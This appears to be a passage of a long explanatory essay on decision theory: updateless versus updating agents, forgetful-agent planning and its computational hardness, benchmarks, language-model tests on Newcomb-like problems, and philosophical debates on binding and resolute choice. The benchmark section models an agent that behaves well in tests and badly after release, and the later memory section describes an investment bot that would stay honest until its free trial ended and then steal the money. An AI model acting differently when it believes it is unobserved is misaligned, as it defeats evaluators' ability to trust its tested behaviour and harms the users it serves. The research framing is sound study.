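This gain is zero at the best policy, where p is about 0.99983, so a person should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. Neal calculates that this earns about eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Under the prior, the slope of the policy's value is exactly four times the gain above, which agrees with Taylor's theorem for an agent that makes four choices.

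The example also shows that the theorem does not rule out worse stable policies. If everyone involved expects to take both boxes, a single simulation that takes one box cannot change the majority. The formula gives a loss of $250 for taking one box, so always taking both is stable under CDT. That policy earns $1,000, while the best policy earns just over $1,000,000. An agent can believe that it may be a simulation and still follow the worse policy. Neal avoids this result by starting from the best policy and assuming that everyone involved uses the same probability.

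### Agents that predict themselves

An updating agent can also take account of similar agents without wondering whether it is one of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, whereas an ordinary learning agent forms beliefs about its environment and treats its own behaviour as separate. Because these agents predict their own acts along with everything else, an act can be evidence about other agents that work in a similar way.

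In a prisoner's dilemma with Dorothea's payoffs and a twin who decides only once, cooperating is worth 3c, where c is the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent does. Defecting is worth 2 + 3d, where d is the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent defects. The agent should therefore cooperate if c − d is greater than 2/3. An agent that knows its twin is an exact copy sets c to 1 and d to 0, so it cooperates.

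Meulemans and colleagues give their idealised agents a prior that favours universes a short program can describe. A universe with two similar agents usually has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the program can describe both. The agents therefore expect some similarity from the start, without being told how similar they are, and revise that expectation as they learn.

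Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among those an agent considers possible, its predictions become accurate. Groups of such agents then approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with those of others. This is weaker than ex ante optimality, because an agent gets no evidence about acts it never takes, and its beliefs about them may remain wrong. For example, two agents that wrongly think they are dissimilar could go on defecting.

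These agents also differ from Taylor's in how they would respond to Omega's request. Like any updating EDT agent, they would refuse if they were certain that the coin had landed tails and that they were not copies in Omega's forecast. A thirder who follows CDT would also refuse if it were certain of both, but Taylor's agent cannot be certain of both because it might be the copy.

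## Computing the best policy, and the test suites built from these cases

An agent that compares all its whole policies will find the best one, provided it can finish the comparison. The commuter with the umbrella had four policies to compare. Suppose instead that an agent goes through five steps. At each step it receives one of two observations and chooses one of two acts, and it remembers everything it has observed. Its policy must specify an act for every sequence of observations it might have received so far. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 such sequences, with two possible acts for each, so there are 2⁶² policies.

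| Steps | Observation sequences | Policies without randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 62 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 | 126 | about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

A computer that checked a billion policies a second would need 146 years to check every policy for five steps. The growth is double-exponential because the number of sequences roughly doubles with each step, and each additional sequence doubles the number of policies.

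In ordinary problems, the agent doesn't have to go through this list. If the four assumptions behind the umbrella example hold, it can work backwards from the last step and compare two acts for each of the 62 sequences. This shortcut fails if a predictor can respond to each policy in an arbitrary way. She might pay for only one policy, and an agent that could only evaluate policies one at a time might have to try them all. But describing an arbitrary predictor could take 4.6 × 10¹⁸ payoffs, one for each policy, so it is more useful to ask how hard the search is when the problem has a short description.

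### Policies as points on a surface

Problems with a forgetful agent often have short descriptions, and they can include predictors that run copies of the agent. The absent-minded driver's policy is a single number, p, and its value is 4p(1 − p) + p². In every problem of this kind, the policy's value is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, because each possible ending contributes its payoff multiplied by the probabilities of the acts and chance events that lead to it. If an ending requires the agent to repeat an act unknowingly, the probability of that act is squared or raised to a higher power.

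The translation also works in reverse. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* with the polynomial 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. We can picture their construction as three rooms called x, y and z, each with a left and a right door. A fair coin decides the agent's route. On heads, the agent visits room x twice and then room y, and wins 4 if it goes left every time. On tails, it visits x, y and z once each, and loses 6 if it goes left every time. Going right at any point ends the game with 0. The agent sees only which room it is in. If x, y and z are its probabilities of going left in those rooms, its expected payoff is ½ × 4x²y − ½ × 6xyz, which is the original polynomial. The best policy is to go left in x and y and right in z, for an average payoff of 2.

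Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is therefore the same problem as finding the highest point of a polynomial surface. The surface can have many peaks, so a search that only moves uphill may stop at one that isn't the highest.

### Why the search is hard

Suppose a host has a list of requests about a party, such as "invite Ann, or leave out Ben, or invite Cara". Doing any one of the three things satisfies the request. A friend picks a request at random and names its three people, one at a time, to the host's assistant. The assistant answers "invite" or "leave out" to each name without remembering any earlier names or answers. She wins 1 if her answers satisfy the request and 0 otherwise.

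Since she hears only a name, her answer about Ann can't depend on which request mentions Ann. If she doesn't randomise, her policy is a guest list, and its expected payoff is the fraction of requests that the list satisfies. This fraction is quick to compute for a given list, but with 100 possible guests there are about 10³⁰ lists.

Deciding whether some list satisfies every request is a standard example of an NP-complete problem. A suitable list makes a "yes" quick to check, and a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check in this way. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

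Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that it is hard to decide whether a forgetful agent has a policy worth at least a given amount. Approximating the answer is also hard. Tewolde and colleagues explain that the proof also covers deciding whether some policy reaches a target or every policy misses it by a fixed margin, for margins below one-eighth. The one-eighth comes from the party example, where a random guest list fails a request only if it gets all three parts wrong, and so satisfies seven-eighths of the requests on average. A list that good is easy to find, but it is hard to tell whether a much better one exists.

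An agent with perfect memory can find its best policy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, the diagram of all possible histories. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that the problem can be hard for a forgetful agent, even if all its decision points look alike and no history contains more than three moves. Their proof allows any number of acts at each point, but if the numbers of acts and of distinguishable situations are fixed, the search stays manageable however often the agent faces the same situation. The driver's problem would still be easy on a highway with a thousand exits, because he would have only one probability to choose.

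A CDT equilibrium, a policy that an updating agent with thirder weighting would keep to, is easier to find than the best policy. A fast method exists if moderate precision is enough, but the problem seems to become hard again when the required precision is extremely high. Computer scientists working on large problems therefore usually look for an equilibrium, even though it may not be the best policy.

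### Sixty-one problems

Tewolde and colleagues built the first set of benchmark problems for forgetful agents. It contains 61 problems of three types, and their trees have between 86 and about 23 million nodes.

In the simulation problems, a tester may run an agent several times before releasing it, and the agent can't tell a test from the real thing. It can act well or badly by the tester's standards. A single bad act in a test ends the game, usually with a payoff of 0. In a small example, the agent gets 10 for acting badly after release and 1 for acting well. The tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. If the agent acts well with probability g, its policy is worth

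(10 − 9g) × (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)

The first factor is the payoff after release and the second is the chance of getting that far. The agent's best policy is to act well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always acting well is worth 1. Always acting badly is worth 2, and this policy is stable because, when g is close to zero, raising it slightly loses more value after release than it gains in the tests. A search that starts near that policy can therefore end there.

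The detection problems resemble the game Battleship. In each round, the agent picks a candidate from a network, hoping to find members of hidden groups. It remembers its hits but forgets its misses, so it has to randomise to avoid repeating them. A medical system might face the same problem if it had to delete the records of people found to be unsuitable donors. With one ship, two squares and two shots, an agent that always picks the same square hits the ship half the time, while one that tosses a coin for each shot hits it three quarters of the time.

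The remaining problems are random trees, with three to five acts at each decision point and payoffs between 0 and 1. They guard against a biased choice of examples.

### Finding a peak

Gurobi, a commercial program, searches for the best policy overall and proves that no other policy is better. It finished on only 17 of the 61 problems. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on other problems with more than about 20,000, usually with a four-hour limit. Even on a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, it needed more than four minutes to find a policy that the faster methods found in seconds.

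The faster methods search only for CDT equilibria. Projected gradient descent repeatedly shifts the agent's probabilities in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest, then adjusts them to be valid probabilities again. Someone has to choose the size of each shift, which regret matching doesn't require. For each observation, regret matching keeps a running score of how much better each act would have done than the current policy, then chooses acts in proportion to their positive scores. A variant called regret matching+ resets negative scores to zero, so an act that did badly early on can recover quickly.

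| Method | Problems on which it finished | Problems on which it matched the highest value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Projected gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad, a more adaptive gradient method | 60 | 37 |
| Regret matching | 51 | 43 |
| Regret matching+ | 55 | 43 |

Gurobi finishes when it proves that no policy is better than the one it has found, while the other methods finish when they come within a millionth of an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues ran each of the other methods from 12 random starting policies and recorded the median result. For the gradient methods, they tried several settings on each problem (27 combinations for AMSGrad) and kept the fastest, which gave those methods an advantage.

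They describe regret matching as often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. But in their timings on problems that both finished, regret matching was at most about twenty times faster, and gradient descent was occasionally quicker. On a simulation problem with four million nodes, gradient descent took 45 minutes and regret matching+ took seven. The difference is clearer on large detection problems, many of which gradient descent never finished. On one with 2.2 million nodes, gradient descent ran out of time at a value of 16.20, while regret matching reached 16.36 in under two and a half hours. AMSGrad stopped after 23 minutes at only 15.87.

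Regret matching's higher values were surprising because people had mainly used it for two-player zero-sum games. Tewolde and colleagues don't have a theoretical explanation for the result, but they cite a later proof that a version of regret matching+ always approaches an equilibrium, while plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

None of these methods guarantees the best policy. An equilibrium may not even be locally optimal if the agent can meet the same observation more than once. The faster methods found equally good policies on the simulation problems that Gurobi solved, but not always on the random problems. On one random problem with 35,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a policy worth 1.00 when it ran out of time, and no other method's median was above 0.95.

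The paper also constructs polynomials on which the methods fail. Suppose an agent wins 16 for going left, left, right and right in that order, and remembers nothing between turns. If x is its probability of going left, the policy is worth 16x²(1 − x)². The best policy is to toss a fair coin each time, which wins 1 on average. Unless regret matching starts exactly at one half, its first step takes it to always left or always right. Both are worth 0, and the slope at each is 0, so it stays there. Gradient descent succeeds if it starts close enough to one half. On another polynomial, gradient descent can get stuck on a small peak in the middle, while regret matching jumps to one of two peaks nine times as high. Both methods usually fail on some other polynomials. On one of these, about 95% of random starting points lead to a value of about 0.1, although the best policy is worth 8.1.

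### How much forgetting can cost

An agent that forgets too much may do poorly even with the best policy. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure the loss from forgetting by the value of recall, which is the best expected payoff with perfect memory divided by the best expected payoff without it. The absent-minded driver averages 4/3 under his best plan. If he could remember whether he had passed an exit, he would always get home, for a payoff of 4, so his value of recall is 3.

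Perfect memory here restores only what the agent once knew. In one example, a forgetful agent can average 2/3 and one that remembers can average 3/2. If the agent that remembers could also see the result of a chance event it had never observed, it would get 2, but the extra 1/2 is the value of new information.

When a single agent is choosing its best policy, memory can be valuable only if the problem involves absentmindedness or chance. Without either, the agent can plan one complete route in advance and gains nothing by remembering its earlier acts.

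Berker and colleagues bound the loss from absentmindedness by asking how often an agent could reach a given ending if it aimed only at that ending. The driver has to continue once and leave once to get home. If he aims only for home, his best method is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time, so his value of recall can't be above 4. The bound is exact for an agent that wins only if it goes left for the first half of its turns and right for the second half. Memory multiplies that agent's payoff by 16 with four turns, as in the example where regret matching failed, and by 1,024 with ten turns.

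As an example of chance alone, suppose one of n symbols comes up at random. The agent sees it and must name it twice, but has forgotten it by the second time. It wins one time in n, whereas with memory it would always win. More generally, when there is no absentmindedness, the loss is at most the number of chance results a plan may have to handle. Berker and colleagues prove that the two bounds multiply when a problem has both absentmindedness and chance. No single upper limit covers all problems, and computing the exact value of recall is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete questions. Deciding which facts an agent should remember, if it can remember only some of them, is also NP-hard, even with a device that instantly supplies the best policy for any choice of facts.

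These results assume that the agent finds its best policy. An agent that settles for an equilibrium may do worse with a better memory. In one example, a forgetful agent has only one equilibrium, always going left, which yields 1. An agent with perfect memory has a second equilibrium that yields almost nothing. In that equilibrium, the agent avoids the good first act because it plans to follow it with a bad one, and it never revises that plan because it never reaches the second choice. Berker and colleagues exclude such cases with a stricter kind of equilibrium, which requires sensible plans for situations that the agent could have reached.

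They also describe a class of problems in which an EDT equilibrium can't be too much worse than the best policy. A problem is in this class if following one good policy on a single observation, with the rest of the policy unchanged, still earns something on average over the observations. The coin game with prizes of $10 and $20 is in the class, and their formula guarantees that any equilibrium earns at least a quarter of the best payoff, or $5. The worst equilibrium earns about $6.67. If the prize for taking the larger sum on both faces were a million dollars, the guarantee would be a much smaller fraction of the best payoff.

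When several players interact, one player's memory can leave them all worse off. Suppose Alice is considering letting an investment bot manage her money after a free trial. The bot could steal the money once it has access, but if it tries to steal during the trial, she finds out and leaves. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly, because trying to steal is too likely to expose it. A bot that remembers the trial would behave well until it ended and then steal. Alice foresees this and never starts the trial, so both she and the bot lose out. Forgetting works like the contract in counterfactual mugging, because it prevents the bot from exploiting what it would otherwise learn.

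### Questions for language models

Another set of tests measures whether language models understand these problems. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. The dataset has since become DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 537 handwritten questions, most of them by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, which a second expert checked, and random guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer.

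In at least one of the questions with a correct answer, that answer depends on whether the agent updates. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces part of this question, in which Alice is about to face the transparent Newcomb problem and has to decide whether to buy and wear a sleep mask. An updating EDT agent would pay for the mask as a blindfold, while an agent that follows the best policy doesn't need one.

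In the original 2024 results, models that did better on the questions with correct answers were more likely to favour taking one box, as were models that scored higher on general tests of ability. By August 2026, the questions had become too easy to separate the best models. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, or all but about eight of the 407. This score covers all the questions, so it doesn't show how well the model handles updating in particular.

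A high score also doesn't show which theory a model would follow. A model can work out what a CDT agent would do without following CDT itself. The attitude questions test this more directly, but answers to the ordinary Newcomb's problem can't show whether a model updates.

An informal test from early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty. All seven took one box and gave the thirder's answer. The author warned that the wording may have influenced the models and that their stated confidence varied between runs.

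The author then reduced the million-dollar prize to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010, so an EDT agent and a planner should each switch to taking both. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both. Grok calculated nearly the same averages as DeepSeek but still took one box, which its calculation did not support.

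The test also included a case in which a gene causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, while smoking itself does no harm. Simple EDT advises against smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Six models said they would smoke, and one declined to answer, so their choice of one box doesn't show that they follow simple EDT. This matters for their thirder answers too, because a thirder who follows EDT can accept bets that guarantee a loss. The author suggested trying Parfit's hitchhiker next, where an updating agent and a planner would answer differently.

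## Whether doing best in advance makes a choice rational

The benchmark problems for forgetful agents rank policies by their expected payoff before the agent has observed anything. Defenders of updateless theory judge decision procedures by the same standard. They argue that an agent with a good decision procedure would not want to replace it before a problem begins. An agent that updates would want to replace its procedure before counterfactual mugging or the transparent Newcomb problem, and would even pay to do so. They conclude that updating first and then choosing the best act is a defective procedure.

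The premise about updating agents is true only if the agent understands the problem early enough. A CDT agent wants to bind itself before Omega examines it but not afterwards, and an agent that first hears of the game after losing the toss never wanted to bind itself. The other premise is more controversial. A person may wish in advance that she were going to choose differently, but that doesn't settle whether her later choice is a mistake.

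### Rules that recommend themselves

In 1982, Brian Skyrms suggested treating the choice of a decision rule as a decision problem and asking whether someone who used a rule to make that choice would pick the same rule. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) makes this test precise. For an agent with given beliefs and values, a rule passes if the policies its followers carry out are among those that rank highest under the rule.

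Meacham doesn't expect any rule to pass this test for every agent. Suppose someone has seen a coin land heads and knows she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would rather be someone who always bets on heads than someone who follows EDT. Someone who cares about happiness now, but expects to care only about money later, would also want her later self to follow a different rule. The trouble in these cases comes from lost information or changed values, so they don't discredit EDT. Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who expect to update correctly, keep their values and follow the rule. This excludes the absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty, who lose information, but still includes most problems with predictors.

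EDT fails the restricted test in the transparent-box case. It also does badly in Frank Arntzenius's baseball example, which Meacham discusses.

| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether she will win it. Whichever message she hears, EDT favours the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of the Yankees' $1, and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. Following EDT, she loses $7 on average over ten games. A CDT gambler ignores the predictor, who has no influence on the games, and gains $7 on average by betting on the Yankees. An EDT gambler who could choose one policy for both messages in advance would also bet on the Yankees.

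CDT has difficulties of its own, even without a revealing message. In a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous, a man knows that Death has predicted which city he will be in, Damascus or Aleppo, and will meet him there. Reed Richter's version starts the man in the desert, an hour's walk from each city and five hours before nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still outside. As the man walks towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is waiting there, so under CDT he turns back, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He can foresee that he will spend four extra hours in the desert, tired and thirsty, before settling for the nearer city.

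The example that started the philosophical debate about binding involves no predictor. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, and expulsion is worth −10.

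Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece won't influence whether she takes the others. Then taking it gains her its value whatever she does about the rest, since one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. She therefore takes every piece and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had taken only the first hundred, she would have had almost 1.

### Should inability to bind be an excuse?

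Arntzenius and colleagues defend Eve. If she could irrevocably bind herself, she could commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. A resolution that she could drop would not help, because after a million pieces she would gain by taking another. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and wants the best for her. No adviser can influence the others, so each should recommend taking his piece, and together they get her expelled. (An adviser who followed EDT might refuse, taking his refusal as evidence that the others would refuse too.)

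They don't think it helps to say that Eve's sequence of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. People face decisions one at a time, so a rule that applied only to the whole sequence would give Eve no reason to refuse any particular piece. On their view, agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

Meacham generalizes this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle. If a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. The principle would excuse CDT for Eve's expulsion and for the four hours in the desert. It would also excuse EDT for the transparent boxes and the baseball bets, since an EDT agent would bind itself before seeing the boxes or hearing the predictor. But it helps EDT more than CDT, because it would not excuse a CDT agent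 for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. No commitment could then influence the forecast, so the agent would have no reason to make one.

Meacham rejects the excuse that an agent does badly only because it can't bind itself in advance. A problem in which the agent can bind itself has additional options, so it is a different problem. He compares it to giving the man in the desert a coin whose result Death can't predict. The coin would give him an even chance of surviving, but that doesn't settle what he should do without one. Omniscience would help him too, and nobody thinks this excuses a theory that gives bad advice to everyone who isn't omniscient. Inability to bind would be a good excuse if no rule could avoid the bad result without binding, but Meacham argues that some rules can.

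His own rule tells the agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. Write c₀ and u₀ for the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The "cohesive" expected utility of a policy π is a sum over possible worlds w:

CoEU(π) = Σ_w c₀(w : π) × u₀(w)

The colon stands for supposing that the agent has the policy, either evidentially or causally, depending on the theory. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and does what it prescribes for her present beliefs, values and options. What she has learned still matters, because it determines which part of the policy applies. An agent who follows this rule may stop after a finite number of pieces of apple without having made any promise to herself.

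Meacham is right that if the complaint is about how an agent used the options it had, giving it more options doesn't answer the complaint. But his argument starts from results that are already counterintuitive. Eve loses her place in the Garden, and she would have been better off in the actual world under another rule. An agent that refuses to pay Omega after tails, however, loses nothing in the actual world, and many people find the refusal sensible. The two sides disagree about whether that refusal needs an excuse.

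*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* treats Eve's case as a problem for an argument philosophers often make, that a set of preferences is irrational because someone could exploit it for a sure loss. Eve can be exploited in this way, though her preferences have no obvious defect. If neither binding herself nor some account of how she deliberates can solve her problem, a sure loss doesn't prove that an agent is irrational. The Dutch books against Sleeping Beauty would then need further support.

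### Planning around oneself, or keeping to the plan

Philosophers distinguish several ways to approach a series of choices. A myopic agent ignores its later choices. A sophisticated agent predicts them, usually by working backwards from the last, and chooses the best option given those predictions. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even when it would otherwise have chosen differently. In Parfit's desert, a sophisticated hitchhiker foresees that he won't pay in the city, so he looks for a contract that would force him to. A resolute hitchhiker promises to pay and then pays.

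Edward McClennen is the best-known defender of resolute choice. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he set out conditions on choice over time that each seem plausible but can conflict, and argued that rational agents can coordinate with their future selves by letting a plan guide them. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he extended the idea to societies, where people often gain if everyone treats certain rules as real constraints. On the standard theory, a rule is only a "maxim" that each person may set aside when another act has better consequences, so people who follow that theory must settle for a second-best outcome.

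Adding willpower to an ordinary decision theory isn't enough to produce resolute choice. Meacham points out that an agent who plans only what CDT recommends, and always carries out her plan, gets the same result as any other CDT agent. If she plans something CDT doesn't recommend and carries it out, she is no longer following CDT. McClennen therefore has to defend a different account of what it is rational to do when the time comes to act.

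David Gauthier offered an account of this kind in essays from the 1990s. On his view, an agent should carry out a plan if it can still expect to do better by carrying it out than it would have done without adopting the plan. The hitchhiker in the city should therefore hand over the $1,000, since without his plan to pay he would be dead in the desert. Someone whose threat has failed should not carry it out, because doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

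Gauthier's test supports refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. An agent that planned to pay and then sees tails would lose $100 by keeping to the plan, but would have lost nothing without it. Likewise, an agent that planned to take Left in *Bomb* and finds the bomb there would do worse by keeping to the plan than if it had never made it. UDT and Gauthier's test agree about plans that have worked but disagree about plans that were good bets and failed. Gauthier's test fits many people's reactions better than a theory that treats the hitchhiker and the mugging alike. But an agent known to use the test could not get Omega's $10,000, since Omega would foresee the refusal.

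Meacham's rule differs from both McClennen's and Gauthier's because it doesn't require the agent to have made a plan. This is an advantage for an agent who meets a problem without warning, but the rule can give poor advice to an agent who will follow only part of the best policy. Suppose an alcoholic likes her local bar. An evening there without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 6, and an evening of drinking 0. She expects to give in if she goes. A sophisticated agent in her position stays at home and gets 6. Meacham concedes that under his rule she should go to the bar, because "go and don't drink" is the best policy, even though she will probably end up with 0.

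### A person at a time

Resolute agents give authority to their own earlier plans but not to other people's. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, rejects this kind of difference in the case of belief. He describes a physicist, Frank, who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. At a conference in Frankfurt, different physicists hold the same range of views. Hedden thinks Frank's case differs from theirs because the physicists have different evidence, while Frank's stays the same all day. If the physicists all had the same evidence, they ought to agree too. In his view, then, Frank's irrationality doesn't show that a person has to agree with himself over time in a way that different people don't have to agree with each other.

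Hedden argues that what a person ought to believe at a time doesn't depend directly on what she believes at other times. He also argues that her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about anyone else's. In one argument, he imagines a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden argues that we can use each duplicate's present evidence to work out what she should believe, without settling that question.

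The machine also raises a problem for resolute choice. Suppose the woman had resolved to pay Omega, and Omega approaches the duplicate in Los Angeles. If a plan binds only the person who made it, the duplicate needs a theory of personal identity before she can decide whether to pay. If it binds anyone with the right memories, a defender of resolute choice has to explain why remembering a plan gives it authority.

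*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2015) is about action, and discusses people who can foresee that their desires will lead them to ruin themselves. For Hedden, a person's options at a time are the decisions she can make then. Eve can decide about the piece in front of her, but if she can't bind herself, "take a million pieces and stop" is not among her options. Each of her decisions can be the best one available even though together they ruin her, so although she may lack a useful ability, she never chooses wrongly.

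This view removes one reason for accepting the argument from self-replacement. If a person's earlier self has no special authority over her, its wish that she would choose differently doesn't alone show that she chooses badly. But the view doesn't establish that she should judge acts by her updated probabilities. Meacham describes a second version of his rule that uses only the agent's current values and her current opinion about what her initial probabilities might have been. On his preferred reading of "initial", these probabilities also don't depend on the agent's history. They are the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence. An agent could consult them at every moment without deferring to anyone's past plans, so Hedden's principles count against resolute choice but are compatible with an updateless theory.

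### Newcomb Insurance

The plan an agent would make in advance can differ from what the agent would choose when the time comes, even if the agent learns nothing about the world in between. Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* contains an example called Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz examines in detail in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. A predictor who is almost always right has put $100 in an opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box. A second, transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before looking inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

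| Plan | She expected one box | She expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A CDT agent choosing a whole plan would never include a bet on "right". Whatever the predictor expected, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right".

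But when the agent has to bet, it is nearly certain that the forecast was right, so it bets "right". A sophisticated CDT agent foresees this. If it is also confident that it will take one box, it expects $125 from taking one and only $25 from taking both, because taking both would lose it the bet. So it can settle on taking one box and betting "right", even though it knows of a plan that would have paid $50 more.

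Ahmed uses the example against the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That argument relies on the principle that an agent should not choose an act if it knows that a particular alternative would leave it better off. He holds that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of acts, which CDT violates in this example.

Schwarz replies that the original principle is about making the most of what one controls. At the first stage, the agent can't control how it will bet, and at the second it can't change how many boxes it took. It should treat its later act much like another person's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better by both cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. On this view, someone who evaluates whole plans imagines controlling several acts at once, which the agent can never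 do.

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds a fair coin that the agent may use to choose between one box and two. The predictor can foresee that the agent will toss the coin but not how it will land. A CDT agent can then settle on only one plan, which is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". If it settled on taking one box, for example, it would expect the opaque box to be full and would prefer to take both boxes and bet "wrong". With the coin plan, the opaque box is full half of the time, and the agent averages $75. An agent that chooses one step at a time can settle on taking one box. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, so the agent gets $125.

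This last result depends on the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, in which the agent picks the best of the choices it could stably make. A more permissive version allows either choice. On Schwarz's version, an agent offered the power to bind itself at the start should leave that power unused, because having it would be a sign that the opaque box may be empty. Eve's case, by contrast, suggested that binding can only help.

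A commenter named Dmitri gave an example in which CDT's choice is harder to excuse. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A perfect predictor leaves the box the agent will end up with empty, puts $100 in the next one and puts a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent holds A. If it expects to keep A, it thinks B contains $100, so exchanging seems to gain $40. If it expects to exchange A for B, it thinks B is empty and A contains the bill, so exchanging loses $60 while keeping A would lose $100. Under CDT the agent therefore always pays $60 and ends up with an empty box that it could have picked at the start for free.

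Schwarz answered that an agent who remains undecided at the first stage may have no reason to exchange if the predictor can't foresee what the agent will decide. He agreed that the agent has to pay if the predictor can foresee this, and he found that case worrying.

These examples make it difficult to treat dynamic consistency as a requirement of rationality without further argument. In Newcomb Insurance with a coin, the agent that departs from the only plan it could have chosen does better than one that can choose the plan. In the three-box case, the departure costs the agent $60 with no benefit. How well the agent does is what matters in both cases, and the mismatch between plan and act doesn't determine that. Updating doesn't cause the mismatch either. An EDT agent also updates, but it has no conflict because it values taking one box and betting "right" at about $125 both in advance and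 at each step.

### Which problems are fair

Judging decision theories by their results requires deciding which problems count. Gibbard and Harper answered the complaint that CDT agents end up poorer by pointing out that if a good predictor rewards people for being irrational, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Meacham objects that this shows only that CDT is consistent. An evidential theorist would reply that the rational act is the one predictors reliably reward.

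Arbital states the disagreement in terms of fair problems. For an updateless agent, a problem is fair if the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any observation, including those it never makes. For an agent that updates, a problem is fair only if the payoff depends on how the agent behaves given the observations it actually receives. The ordinary Newcomb's problem is fair by both standards. Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging are unfair by the second. In the first of these, a man is left in the desert because of what he would have done in a city he never reached. In the other, an agent that sees heads gets nothing because it would have refused to pay if the coin had landed tails.

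We can't use either standard to decide between the theories. If payoffs depend only on the agent's policy and on chance, and we score agents by their expected payoff under the prior, then UDT1.1 gets the best possible score by definition. Someone who defends updating can also restrict the problems until updating gets the best score. The wider standard does have the advantage of covering more of life, since lenders, employers and enemies all respond to what they think a person would do. But a theory of how to deal with such people need not cover what to do once they have responded.

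The score is open to dispute for a similar reason. Critics have asked Meacham why it is reasonable for an agent to do what looks best by its initial probabilities instead of its current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current probabilities, they are assuming the theory in dispute. His opponents can give the same answer when someone objects that an updating agent does worse by its prior. Meacham bases his own case on which rule gives the intuitively correct advice, so the dispute again depends on the individual problems. People's intuitions about Eve are much more uniform than their intuitions about Omega.

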